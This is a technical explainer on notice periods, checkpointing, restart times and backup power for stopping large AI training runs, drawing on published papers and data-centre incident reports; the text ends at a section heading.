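# Notice periods and stop procedures for halting large AI training runs

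## What has to happen before a training run can stop

A training run is the continuous computation that produces or improves an AI model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months, in data centres that can draw more than 100 megawatts.

An infrastructure shock can interrupt a large training run by removing power, cooling, network, storage or computing capacity within seconds to days, such as when a transmission line trips, a chiller fails or a cloud provider takes its machines back. A laboratory or a public authority may also order a halt while the equipment still works. The *notice period* is the time between a usable warning and the moment the shock takes effect. The *stop time* is how long the run needs, from the same warning, to reach a state from which it can safely resume and to power down. Planning a stop means comparing the two. The stop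 time depends on what the processors are doing when the warning arrives and how much data they have to save.

### Thousands of processors in step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts a little at a time. In each training step, every GPU runs its own share of a batch of text through the model and calculates how each weight should change to make the predictions slightly better. These proposed changes are called gradients. They differ between GPUs because each has processed different text, so the GPUs pool them over the network before all applying the same update. According to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, no GPU can start the next step until all of them have finished this exchange.

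In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU sends all the others back to the last saved state. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at that scale at Meta, a normal step takes about 20 seconds and something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Smaller runs fail less often. *MoFa* (AIH Training Team, 2025) cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs for Meta's earlier Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours.

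Anyone who trains at this size already has a way to recover from a stop, but engineers designed it for broken parts in a building that is otherwise working. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a full copy of the model, so when a GPU fails, only its group goes offline. This cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. Meta places different groups in different buildings, so such a run might in principle survive the loss of one building, though the design targets failed GPUs and servers. It does not help if the whole site loses power.

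### What a checkpoint must hold

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a run needs in order to continue. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, itemise one from the Allen Institute for AI, for a model with 166.7 billion parameters:

| Item | What it restores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at full precision | The model itself | 621 GiB |
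| Optimizer: first moment | Running average of each weight's gradient | 621 GiB |
| Optimizer: second moment | Running average of each gradient squared | 621 GiB |
| Step counters, position in the data, random-number state, configuration | The run's place in its schedule and its data | Under 0.04 GiB |

Each of the three large items takes four bytes per parameter, for a total of 1,863 GiB, or about two terabytes. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat larger total of fourteen bytes per parameter, because its checkpoints also store the lower-precision copy of the weights that the GPUs calculate with. Tao and colleagues instead rebuild that copy after loading.

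Weights are only a third of the file, and an operator short of time might want to save nothing else. What goes missing then is the optimizer state. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and most large runs use some version of one called Adam:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $\eta$ the learning rate, $m$ and $v$ the two running averages from the table, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a run resumes from weights alone, $m$ and $v$ restart at zero. With Adam's standard settings, the first gradient $g$ gives $m = 0.1g$ and $v = 0.001g^2$. The ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ is then about 3.2 in magnitude whatever the size of $g$, so every weight moves by roughly three times the learning rate. In the middle of a run the ratio is normally well below one, because gradients of opposite sign have largely cancelled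 in $m$ but not in $v$. Adam includes a correction for its earliest steps, but it works only if the step counter also restarts, and it still leaves a ratio of one. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) analyses this "cold start" in a related case, where weights re-enter a partly pruned model late in training, and suggests it as a plausible cause of the jumps in error that follow.

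It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, repeatedly paused the training of a small GPT-2 model. When the full state was restored after every pause, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 24.86, the same as in an uninterrupted run. Without the optimizer state, it rose to 25.61 when the pauses were short and frequent, and to 25.21 when they were long. A pause with a complete checkpoint only delays the run, because each update depends on the weights, the running averages, the learning rate and the next batch of data, and none of these change while the machines are off.

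Mitra's tests ran on a single GPU, and there is contrary evidence about the optimizer state. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports continued training of a 405-million-parameter model on new data, with and without its old optimizer state. The two versions differed slightly at first but reached similar error after 40 billion tokens (word fragments). Those runs raised the learning rate gradually from a low value, which probably softened the first updates. Restarting from the weights alone looks inexact and somewhat wasteful, but workable and better than not restarting.

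The small items in the last row of the table are easier to overlook. One is the position in the data, which a single record number usually can't capture because training examples don't match stored records one to one. Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zephon* that the software that feeds text to the GPUs splits long documents, packs short ones together and shuffles the result, so at any moment it holds part-filled buffers whose contents depend on what it read earlier. Unless the checkpoint includes those buffers, the software has to replay the data from the beginning, which takes longer the further the run has got. Böther and colleagues also resumed a one-billion-parameter model on different numbers of GPUs. With a standard loader, the order of the data changed, and the loss curve changed with it. This matters for recovery from a shock, since capacity may come back piecemeal.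 The checkpoint format of Tao and colleagues allows a run to resume on a different arrangement of GPUs, but their paper includes no measured restore of that kind.

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which documents the training of speech-recognition models, warns that two jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000, because a restart can rebuild the optimizer, the random-number state and the data position differently. These differences produce no error message, and the run continues as a slightly different experiment.

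### What reinforcement learning adds

The description so far covers pretraining, in which a model learns from a prepared body of text. Developers now usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) divides the machines in these runs by role. Trainers hold the weights and update them. Rollout workers run copies of the current model to generate answers. Agent workers handle the model's calls to tools, such as a search engine or a sandbox (an isolated computer where the model can edit files and run code). Generating answers takes most of the time, and one step lasts minutes or even hours, compared with seconds in pretraining.

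The state of the run is spread across several places. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that have to match for every unfinished attempt: the text the model has read and produced so far, the files in its sandbox, and the programs running there. If only the text is saved, it refers to edits that the new sandbox does not contain. The median attempt measured in *Belayer* lasted 460.8 seconds, nearly eight minutes, and *Laminar* (2025) mentions complex tasks in which a single attempt takes hours.

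If a run stops in the middle of a command, the software cannot determine whether the command had no effect, finished, or left half its work behind, and running it again may make matters worse. Faults can also end up in the training data. When researchers deliberately injected an out-of-memory error into a coding task, the model treated the message as part of the task and looked for a memory problem that did not exist instead of examining the real bug. Belayer, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, avoids mismatches between text, files and programs by saving them together between two commands, while the model is generating its next reply. It assumes that nothing in the sandbox can write to the outside, and it cannot restore an open session with a remote service that stores changes.

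An operator in a hurry can discard the unfinished attempts and keep the trainer's last completed state. Chen and colleagues argue for saving that state at every step, since steps are long and saving adds little time to them. If the trainer falls back to older weights than the ones the rollout workers used, the surviving answers will have come from a different version of the model than the one training on them.

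### What an abrupt stop can cost

**Lost work** is the cost operators know best. Pretraining teams typically save a checkpoint every few tens of steps or every hundred, according to Chen and colleagues. With Meta's 20-second step and a save every hundred steps, an abrupt stop destroys up to 33 minutes of work, or about 55,000 GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs. Böther and colleagues price 30,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours at roughly $250,000 at early-2026 cloud rates, so the loss would be more than $250,000 in the worst case and half as much on average. That is small compared with the price of the whole run, and saving more often reduces it.

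**Damage to files or equipment** is rarer and can be worse. A stop in the middle of a save leaves a half-written checkpoint. If that checkpoint overwrote the previous one, or if the restart software treats it as complete, the run may lose far more than half an hour of work. The standard precaution is simple. *CropCop* (2026), a small plant-disease model trained in time-limited computing sessions, wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file and replaced the final file with it only when it was complete. A large run needs the same guarantee across thousands of files at once. The AIH Training Team lists power loss in solid-state drives among the faults that interrupt long runs, but the most serious mechanical risk in this literature is outside the data centre.

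That risk belongs to the third cost, **disturbance to the grid**. GPUs account for more than half of a server's power budget, and because they work in step, their demand rises and falls together. Choukse and colleagues describe swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts within a single job. Swings that repeat at the natural frequency of a generator's shaft can fatigue or even break it. In January 2019, a faulty power-plant unit in Florida whose output swung by about 200 megawatts set off grid oscillations that ended only when the unit went out of service. Stopping a run causes a single drop rather than repeated swings, so this evidence does not show that one halted run would break a turbine. But utility contracts may limit how many megawatts per second a large customer can shed, and may penalise departures from its planned consumption. Even an operator who has saved everything therefore cannot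 simply switch off, and the harm from doing so would fall largely on other people.

### The condition for an orderly stop

All of this reduces to one inequality. A stop is orderly only if

$$N > t_{\text{receive}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{step}} + t_{\text{save}} + t_{\text{power}} + \text{margin}$$

where $N$ is the notice period and the terms on the right are the times to receive and authenticate the warning, to decide, to finish the current step, to save, and to lower the power. Without the margin, the right-hand side is the stop time. Authentication belongs in it because a forged warning that halts a run is itself an attack.

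In a hypothetical example, a grid operator gives 15 minutes' notice. Receiving and checking the message takes 1 minute, deciding what to do takes 4, finishing the current training step takes 1, saving a checkpoint takes 3, and reducing power takes 3. That adds up to 12 minutes, or 14 with a 2-minute margin, so the stop fits with 1 minute to spare. Messages and human decisions take up 5 of the 12 minutes. If the engineer on call needs 6 minutes to decide instead of 4, the total rises to 16 minutes and the plan no longer fits.

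Some of these terms can be reduced when time is short. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that weights and optimizer state stay fixed while the GPUs compute gradients, and change only with the update at the end. An operator can therefore abandon the current step and save the result of the previous one, which loses 20 seconds of work in a pretraining run like Meta's. A reinforcement-learning run with a half-hour step loses more, but an operator with a 15-minute window has no alternative.

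Reported save times can understate $t_{\text{save}}$. *Goku* (2025), a video model with 8 billion parameters, reports saves that pause training for less than 4 seconds. But Chen and colleagues, who use the same checkpointing software, explain that such a pause is mostly the time to copy data from the GPUs into the server's own memory, which is lost if the power fails. The save is complete only when the last byte has reached storage that will survive a power failure. The GPUs can begin to power down once the data has been copied off them, while the network and storage finish the save, so adding the full save time to the full power-reduction time gives a conservative estimate.

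The margin has to cover failures during the stop. The example allows 4 minutes for finishing the step and saving. At Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that some part of the run breaks before the checkpoint is complete. A plan for a run of that size needs time for a second attempt, or an intact earlier checkpoint to fall back on.

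## Measuring how long a run takes to save and restart

The 15-minute example allowed three minutes for saving a checkpoint. Whether that is realistic for a particular run depends on two quantities that an operator can measure in advance:

$$t_{\text{save}} = \frac{S}{B}$$

Here $S$ is the size of the state in bytes and $B$ is the sustained write speed of the storage, summed over all machines writing at once. At twelve bytes per parameter, a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters has a state of 24 terabytes (TB).

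| Sustained write speed | Time to save 24 TB |
|---|---|
| 2 TB per second | 12 seconds |
| 200 GB per second | 2 minutes |
| 20 GB per second | 20 minutes |

The same model on the same GPUs can therefore fit comfortably inside a 15-minute notice period or miss it altogether, depending on the storage.

### Rated speed and real speed

Training runs rarely reach their storage system's rated maximum speed. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence from a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, for which Lablup supplied the scheduling software. In the second half of 2025, 480 of those GPUs trained a model with 102 billion parameters. Each checkpoint was about 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, which is close to the twelve-byte rule. At the storage's maximum write speed of 250 GB per second, a save would take about 5 seconds. Lablup estimates that saves took between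 18 and 32 seconds. The average write rate was 40 GB per second, or 16% of the maximum. These figures are rough because the monitoring system took a reading only every 30 seconds and could have missed short bursts.

The average write request took 2.03 seconds, of which 1.89 seconds was spent waiting in a queue. In 88% of the saves Lablup analysed, at least 50 servers were writing at once. The useful value of $B$ for planning a stop is therefore one the operator has measured with every server writing at the same time.

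Save time also depends on how the software divides the writing among GPUs. *PRISM* (2026) describes tests on storage with a peak speed of 150 GB per second. On 256 GPUs, a save that did not spread the writing across all of them took about 8 seconds. When every GPU wrote its own share, the slowest one took 1.6 seconds in the smallest test and 0.5 seconds in the largest.

Some published save times are calculated rather than measured. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that saving Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters takes 1.2 seconds, using Meta's figure of 2 TB per second for its storage. That assumes about six bytes per parameter. Saving the full twelve bytes would take 2.4 seconds, which is still very short, but few operators have storage that fast.

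### What happens during a save

In a blocking save, every GPU finishes its step and stops. It copies its share of the state into its server's main memory, the server writes that copy to storage, and training resumes once every piece is stored. The state doesn't change during the save, so all the pieces come from the same point in the run, but the GPUs sit idle throughout. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small GPT-3 model on four servers, where a step normally took 1.77 seconds. Blocking saves at every step made training 9.5 times slower.

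An asynchronous save lets training resume as soon as the copy is in main memory, while the server writes to storage in the background. This helps less when saves are very frequent, because the same amount of data still has to move. In the same test, training with an asynchronous save at every step was 8.45 times slower than training without saves, and dividing the checkpoint among the four servers reduced this to 3.5 times.

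*GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) spreads the copying over several training steps. The weights change at every step, so pieces copied at steps 101 and 103 come from different versions of the model. The system therefore also copies the gradients from the intervening steps, and the server's CPU uses them to bring the older pieces up to date. Copying the gradients adds little overhead because in reduced precision they take two bytes per parameter, compared with twelve for the full state. With a one-billion-parameter model, the longest pause in training fell from 36.79 seconds for a standard blocking save to 0.175 seconds.

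That figure covers only the pause in training. The more complex method can take longer to get the data to durable storage. Zhang and colleagues recommend spreading the copy over seven steps, which with Meta's 20-second steps would take more than two minutes before the final write to disk began. When training is about to stop, idle GPUs don't matter, and a plain blocking save gets the data out sooner.

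### Which copies survive which shock

Many recent systems gain speed by keeping checkpoints in memory, on the same server or a neighbouring one, but whether this helps depends on the kind of failure.

| Where the copy is | Program crashes | One server fails | Site loses power | Cloud provider takes the machines back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the same server | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
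| Memory of a neighbouring server | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Disk inside the server | Survives | Out of reach until repair | Survives, but out of reach | Usually lost |
| Separate storage system on the site | Survives | Survives | Survives, but out of reach | Survives if the customer keeps the storage |
| Storage at another site | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The last two columns assume that the write finished before the shock. A flood or a fire could destroy everything except the copy at another site.

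*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves to three of these places. At every step, the system records a compressed version of the gradients, small enough to keep in local memory and in a neighbour's memory. Every 50 steps, it makes a complete copy and sends it to remote storage in the background. To recover, it loads the latest complete copy and replays the recorded gradients. On 16 GPUs in four servers, with models of 20 billion parameters, saving took an average of 3.1 to 3.2 seconds per step, compared with 11.5 to 20 seconds for three other systems. That average mostly reflects the small gradient records, so it doesn't show how long a complete save takes. The extra work slowed training of 40-billion-parameter models by 11% to 15%. *LayerCheck* (2026) reports a similar slowdown, 12% to 20%, from saving at every step during post-training.

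Han and colleagues place the neighbour that holds the second in-memory copy in the same rack, because single servers fail far more often than whole racks and a nearby copy is quicker to make. That is sensible for broken parts, but a power cut erases both memory copies and leaves only the remote one. They describe losing the newest checkpoint from all three places as "exceedingly rare", since it takes a cluster-wide failure during the transfer to remote storage. But a site power cut is a cluster-wide failure, and the transfer can take minutes when the storage is slow. If the power fails during the transfer, the run falls back to the previous complete copy.

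In TierCheck, each GPU process uploads its pieces of a checkpoint and then writes a small marker. Once a coordinating process has confirmed that every marker is present, it publishes a signal that the checkpoint is valid. Recovery ignores any checkpoint without that signal, to avoid loading one that is only half-written.

Bhardwaj and colleagues save the model without using the GPUs. As the GPUs exchange their gradients, a programmable switch sends an extra copy to a few ordinary servers without GPUs. These "shadow" servers apply each update to their own copy of the model, which stays at most one step behind. In tests with 12 training servers, this caused no measurable slowdown. But the shadow copy is still in memory, and the competing systems were tested with a dummy file system that discards whatever it receives. The results therefore compare how much each system slows training and leave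 out the time to reach durable storage. The method also needs further work before it suits runs that split the weights across GPUs, as many large ones do. It could be useful in a power cut because a few ordinary servers would be much easier to keep running on batteries than thousands of GPUs, though nobody has tested it for that purpose.

### How much work an unannounced stop destroys

If a run saves at regular intervals and a shock can come at any moment, the shock will on average arrive halfway between two saves. The expected loss is half the interval. When the save runs in the background, the time it takes to reach durable storage has to be added, because the newest checkpoint is useless until it is complete. With $T$ for the interval and $N_{\text{GPU}}$ for the number of GPUs, the loss in GPU-hours is

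$$\text{lost work} = N_{\text{GPU}} \left(\frac{T}{2} + t_{\text{save}}\right)$$

During the main phase of training, Lablup's cluster saved every 2.23 hours, so a sudden stop should have lost about 1.1 hours of work on average, half the interval, and the half-minute save adds almost nothing. On 480 GPUs that is roughly 535 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $5 per GPU-hour, the lower end of the early-2026 cloud prices that Böther and colleagues give. Lablup's measured average across 23 abnormal terminations was close to this estimate, at 0.98 hours, or 470 GPU-hours and about $2,350.

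Losses varied widely around the average. Operators lost only 3 to 6 minutes when they deliberately ended a run just after a save, but 2 to 3 hours when it failed unexpectedly late in the interval between saves. The deliberate terminations are a small real-world example of a planned stop, and comparing them with the failures shows that a warning could have saved this run up to roughly two or three hours on 480 GPUs.

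The most familiar figures on lost work come from Llama 3's training run and are now mainly of historical interest. Han and colleagues report that 419 of the run's 466 interruptions were unexpected failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume a save every half hour on 16,384 GPUs. On that assumption, each failure lost 4,096 GPU-hours of work and all 419 together lost 1.7 million, worth about $15 million at the prices they use. The half-hour interval comes from Meta's earlier work on recommendation models, so the total estimates what the run could have lost, and Meta's actual losses may have been quite different.

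### How often to save

Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time away from training. In 1974 John Young published a simple formula for the best compromise. Let $\delta$ be the training time that one save costs, and $M$ the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction $\delta/T$ of the run. Failures come at a rate of $1/M$ and each destroys $T/2$ on average, which takes up a further $T/2M$. The total fraction wasted is

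$$W(T) = \frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $-\delta/T^2 + 1/2M = 0$, and so

$$T^* = \sqrt{2\delta M}, \qquad W(T^*) = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{M}}$$

At this interval the two kinds of waste are equal. Zhang and colleagues add a third term for the time to reload after each failure. This term raises the total waste but does not depend on $T$, so the best interval stays the same.

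On Lablup's cluster, a save took 18 seconds and the mean time between failures was 56.2 hours, so saving every 45 minutes would have wasted the least compute. The actual interval was three times as long. Lablup estimates that this wasted 2.20% of the run, compared with about 1.33% at the best interval. On 480 GPUs, the difference is about 100 GPU-hours, or $500, per day. In a later phase, the team shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes and came within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum waste. Waste changes little near the best interval, so an operator doesn't need to get it exactly right.

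Meta estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail once every 18 minutes. With a blocking save of 12 seconds, as in the fastest row of the first table, the best interval between saves is 2.7 minutes, and the run still wastes 15% of its time. That is about 360,000 GPU-hours per day, or $1.8 million. If a save takes 2 minutes, the formula gives an interval of 8.5 minutes and a waste of 47%, but it is unreliable here because it assumes that saves are short compared with the time between failures. If asynchronous saving cuts the pause to 2 seconds, the waste drops to about 6%, with a save every 66 seconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that each background write must also finish before the next save begins, or the copies pile up in memory. At 200 GB per second, a 24 TB checkpoint takes 2 minutes to write, so the run can't save every 66 seconds as the formula suggests.

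The mean time between failures, $M$, mostly reflects hardware failures, so it is a poor guide to infrastructure shocks. Among roughly 680 interruptions of a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% to hardware and only two to system cooling, and their list of causes doesn't include a loss of site power. Young's formula can set a sensible interval for routine checkpoints, but it doesn't account for the local grid.

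Better protection against small failures can also increase the loss when the whole site goes down. If a run keeps going when one group of GPUs drops out, or recovers from a neighbour's memory, its operator has less reason to write to durable storage often and can save money by doing so less. For a power cut, $T$ is the interval between checkpoints that would survive it.

### The parts of a restart

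Lost work is only part of the delay after a stop. In a post on training with its DGX Cloud service, NVIDIA also includes in downtime the pauses for checkpoints, the time to detect a fault, the shutdown, and the restart up to the point where productive training resumes. According to *MoFa*, a restart may involve only restarting the software on the same machines, replacing only the faulty machines, or having the scheduler place the whole job again. A site-wide shock always requires the last of these, which is the slowest.

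A full restart has four main stages. A scheduler finds enough healthy machines, the GPUs open connections to one another, each server loads the checkpoint and the training data, and the software compiles the model's code and runs a slow first step. Salpekar and colleagues timed these stages at up to 98,000 GPUs. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a much longer time for connecting a smaller cluster, and *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) breaks down the startup time of a 128-GPU job before any tuning.

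| Stage | Measured time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding machines | Up to 5 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues, about 100,000 GPUs |
| | 6 minutes | Recommendation model, 128 GPUs |
| Connecting the GPUs | 17 seconds | Salpekar and colleagues, 16,000 GPUs |
| | About 200 seconds | Salpekar and colleagues, 98,000 GPUs |
| | Up to 1,000 seconds | *FFTrainer*, citing other work, 2,048 GPUs |
| Loading checkpoint and data | 31 minutes (median) | Lablup, 480 GPUs |
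| Starting the training software | 15 minutes | Recommendation model, 128 GPUs |
| Compiling | 30 minutes | Recommendation model, 128 GPUs |
| First step | Several minutes, against a normal 20 seconds | Salpekar and colleagues, about 100,000 GPUs |

The times in the table do not rise steadily with the size of the run. Meta used its own modified version of the communication software to connect 98,000 GPUs in a fifth of the time that *FFTrainer* cites for 2,048. A small team with standard tools may well restart more slowly than a large laboratory with a run 50 times the size.

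Loading also takes longer than dividing checkpoint size by storage speed would suggest. Lablup's storage delivered about 151 GB per second on average during restarts, enough to read the 1.3 TB checkpoint in 9 seconds. The loading phase lasted 31 minutes because it also included reading training data into memory, handling requests and waiting for a few slower servers. Lablup concludes that doubling the speed of the storage network would probably do little to shorten the loading phase.

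Spare machines help with the first stage. Salpekar and colleagues keep a few GPUs on standby so that a job doesn't have to release all its machines and request them again after a single failure. *PHOENIX* (2026) goes further and swaps in a replacement while the rest of the job stays in place. On 64 servers, it took about 30 seconds to get back to where it was, compared with 150 seconds plus the repeated work for a conventional restart. Neither method helps when every machine loses power at once.

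The stages above also assume that the restart works the first time, which it usually did not on Lablup's cluster. Only 13 of 104 sessions that people started by hand reached the training stage, and only 4 of 12 series of automatic retries succeeded. One series failed 30 times in a row. In another case, the scheduler was unable for hours to assemble the 60 servers it needed, because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement. The median gap between periods of training was 1.9 hours when automatic retries succeeded and 3.3 hours when staff had to step in, and the longest gap was 53 hours. The first median rests on only four cases, and retries succeed mainly with the easier faults, so the difference between the medians is weak evidence of the value of automation.

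### How far small tests carry over to 100,000 GPUs

Much of the evidence comes from machines far smaller than those that train the largest models. Han and colleagues used 16 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues used at most four GPUs, with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 12 training servers, and their results for 16,384 GPUs come from a simulation.

Some findings should transfer well to larger runs. Bytes per parameter don't change with model size, and copying data off the GPUs gets easier because each one holds a smaller share. The 40-billion-parameter test by Han and colleagues put about 30 GB of state on each GPU, while a 24 TB state spread over 5,000 GPUs comes to less than 5 GB each. Han and colleagues argue from this that a system that handles their test will scale naturally to larger clusters. That is plausible for the steps each server carries out alone.

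A small test is a much less convincing guide to the full run for anything the servers share, such as storage. When Lablup and its partners first moved from test runs on 2 to 4 servers to the full 60, initialisation took more than 8 hours instead of minutes. Each server's traffic looked normal, but together they flooded the storage system with small, scattered requests, and it took engineers from several companies to find the cause. Connection time also grows faster than the number of GPUs. In Meta's measurements, six times as many GPUs took twelve times as long to connect.

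Failure rates scale more predictably, though only to within a factor of about three. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 30 minutes based on the Llama 3 record, and every 16 minutes based on Lablup's. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which implies one every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs if each server holds eight. Meta's own estimate is one every 18 minutes.

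The combined effect on training time is far from proportional to the number of GPUs. NVIDIA reports less than 1% hardware downtime for runs below 10,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues lost just 3% to 5% of training time on about 32,000 GPUs, using the same approach to recovery that leaves only 44% of the time for training on 100,000. Even these largest measurements are single readings, because Meta could not afford to repeat the experiments, and some stages vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. Small tests are a reasonable way to choose between methods of saving, but the times in a stop plan should come from a rehearsal on the full cluster.

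### Whether lost work or restarting costs more

If a run saves a checkpoint at intervals of $T$ and is stopped at a random point between saves, it loses $T/2$ of work on average. Ignoring the time to write the checkpoint, this loss is greater than the restart time $R$ when the interval between saves is more than twice $R$.

| Run | Average lost work | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| *PHOENIX*, 64 servers, a save every 2.9 hours | About 1.4 hours | 2.5 minutes |
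| Lablup, 480 GPUs, a save every 2.2 hours | 0.98 hours | 1.9 to 3.3 hours |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs, if it saves every 100 steps | 17 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs, if it saves every 2.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |

If a run of Meta's size saves every 20 minutes, or about 60 steps, restarting after a GPU failure uses as much compute as the average loss of unsaved work. That interval is within the usual range for pretraining, so neither loss is clearly larger. Ten minutes of restarting on 100,000 GPUs uses about 17,000 GPU-hours, or $83,000, which is somewhat less than the average loss of unsaved work with a save every hundred steps.

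A site-wide outage makes restarting a larger share of the total loss. All the measured restarts took place in a building with working power, cooling and storage. The closest to an exception is the rack power cut simulated by Han and colleagues, but their recovery time of 24 to 26 seconds covers only loading the checkpoint and redoing the lost steps. After a real outage, staff have to restore the cooling, network and storage and check thousands of servers before the scheduler can begin. A cluster with 3 spare servers out of 63, like Lablup's, can't restart a 60-server job in its original configuration if 4 servers fail to come back. Each extra hour of restarting on 100,000 GPUs costs about $500,000, as much as the average loss from saving once every two hours.

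A warning does little to shorten the restart, which a run needs even after an orderly stop. The notice period directly saves the work done since the last durable checkpoint. If a run already writes a checkpoint every few minutes, that work may be worth only tens of thousands of dollars. A run that saves every two hours has far more to gain from a warning, but it could get most of that benefit by saving more often.

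## Shocks without warning and the time that backup systems buy

Some shocks, such as a transformer failure, a coolant pump failure or a fire, come without warning. Operators can then save a checkpoint only while the building's backup systems keep the GPUs, network and storage running. In some halls, this leaves no time to save.

### Ten hours at a GPU cloud

Nebius, which rents out GPUs, describes a power failure on 10 March 2026 in unusual detail in its *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). At the time, an outside provider was doing scheduled electrical work at the data centre behind Nebius' us-central1 region.

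| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:18 | Racks that run the regional network and control software lose power |
| 15:24 | Public access to storage fails, and Nebius declares an incident |
| 15:45 | Staff confirm that the electrical work is the cause |
| 16:46 | Public access to storage returns |
| 17:04 | The core network recovers |
| 19:53 | A second power cut hits some services during a later phase of the work |
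| 20:54 and 22:37 | Two more short cuts |
| 23:05 | Electrical work stops for the night |
| 00:50 | Full recovery |

Nebius had planned for a limited set of shutdowns during the maintenance, but the failure went well beyond that plan. Some racks were running on batteries while electricians switched them from one power supply to another. After the batteries on the redundant supply ran down, the next transfer went wrong, and several of the switches that select a rack's power source failed.

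A training run needs the network and storage as well as power. During the 82 minutes when storage was impaired, a run whose racks stayed up might have had nowhere to write a checkpoint. The later cuts were a separate hazard. A job that restarted at 17:49, when Nebius had fully restored its network and monitoring, and saved every 2.2 hours, as Lablup's did, would not yet have saved by 19:53. If the cuts hit its racks, it would have lost two hours of work, its second loss that day. After an outage, a run should save much more often than usual until the site is stable.

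Recovery can take far longer than the power cut itself. According to a Nebius post-mortem, on 26 February 2026 a short circuit in cables feeding the cooling equipment in one of its regions drew more than 10,000 amperes. Overcurrent protection disconnected the batteries' output before the load moved to a bypass circuit. The affected servers rebooted within about four minutes, but full recovery took more than 22 hours, partly because many machines restarted at once and some storage volumes did not reattach properly.

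### From the first millisecond to the generators

When grid power fails, capacitors in each server's power supply keep it running for a fraction of a second until an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which combines batteries with fast electronics, takes over. *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, an article from the manufacturer Vertiv, gives a response time of four to five milliseconds for one UPS model. The batteries may sit in a central room and feed a whole hall, or sit in each rack and feed only that rack. A rack battery failure takes down less equipment, but rack batteries don't power the storage or pumps elsewhere in the building.

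Diesel generators start while the batteries carry the load. Once the generators are running steadily, transfer switches connect the building to them. The same sequence begins when a site disconnects from a disturbed grid, as data centres in Virginia did on 22 July 2026. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), by analysts at the Uptime Institute, which researches and certifies data centres, puts the wait before cooling can restart on generator power at up to a minute. Batteries need to last only minutes to bridge this gap, so a site with generators has little reason to buy more. How long they last depends on their age and the load, and an operator should measure it with a discharge test.

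Each handover to backup power can fail. Faults in UPS units, transfer switches and generators are the leading causes of power-related outages in data centres. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) describes how a UPS component blew on 29 August 2025 and cut off 1.2 megawatts, taking down up to 40 racks of computers and up to 40 racks of storage and other infrastructure. Staff noticed only when the diesel generators started.

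A spare UPS doesn't help if both units share a weakness. On 6 August 2026, both UPS systems at a site run by the data-centre company Cologix went offline together after receiving an emergency power-off signal. Cologix (2026) traced the problem to an old remote-control circuit in a shared electrical room, which it has since removed. Emergency power-off lets people make a building safe by disconnecting everything, including the batteries, so backup time in a fire may be zero however large the batteries are. An intruder who reached such a circuit could also cut the backup power.

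Fire and physical attack can also destroy the storage on site. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* describes an incident that took down a government's online services, which came back in stages because many of them depended on one another. A training run is easier to protect because it can resume elsewhere from a copy of its checkpoint, code and training data.

Losing storage or outside network connections while the power is still on is less urgent. The GPUs can keep training during the repair, although every step adds to the work that a second fault would destroy. If the network between the GPUs fails, the run stops at once, but the weights and optimizer state stay in memory. The operator can save them if the servers can reach storage by another path.

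### Why many GPUs have no batteries

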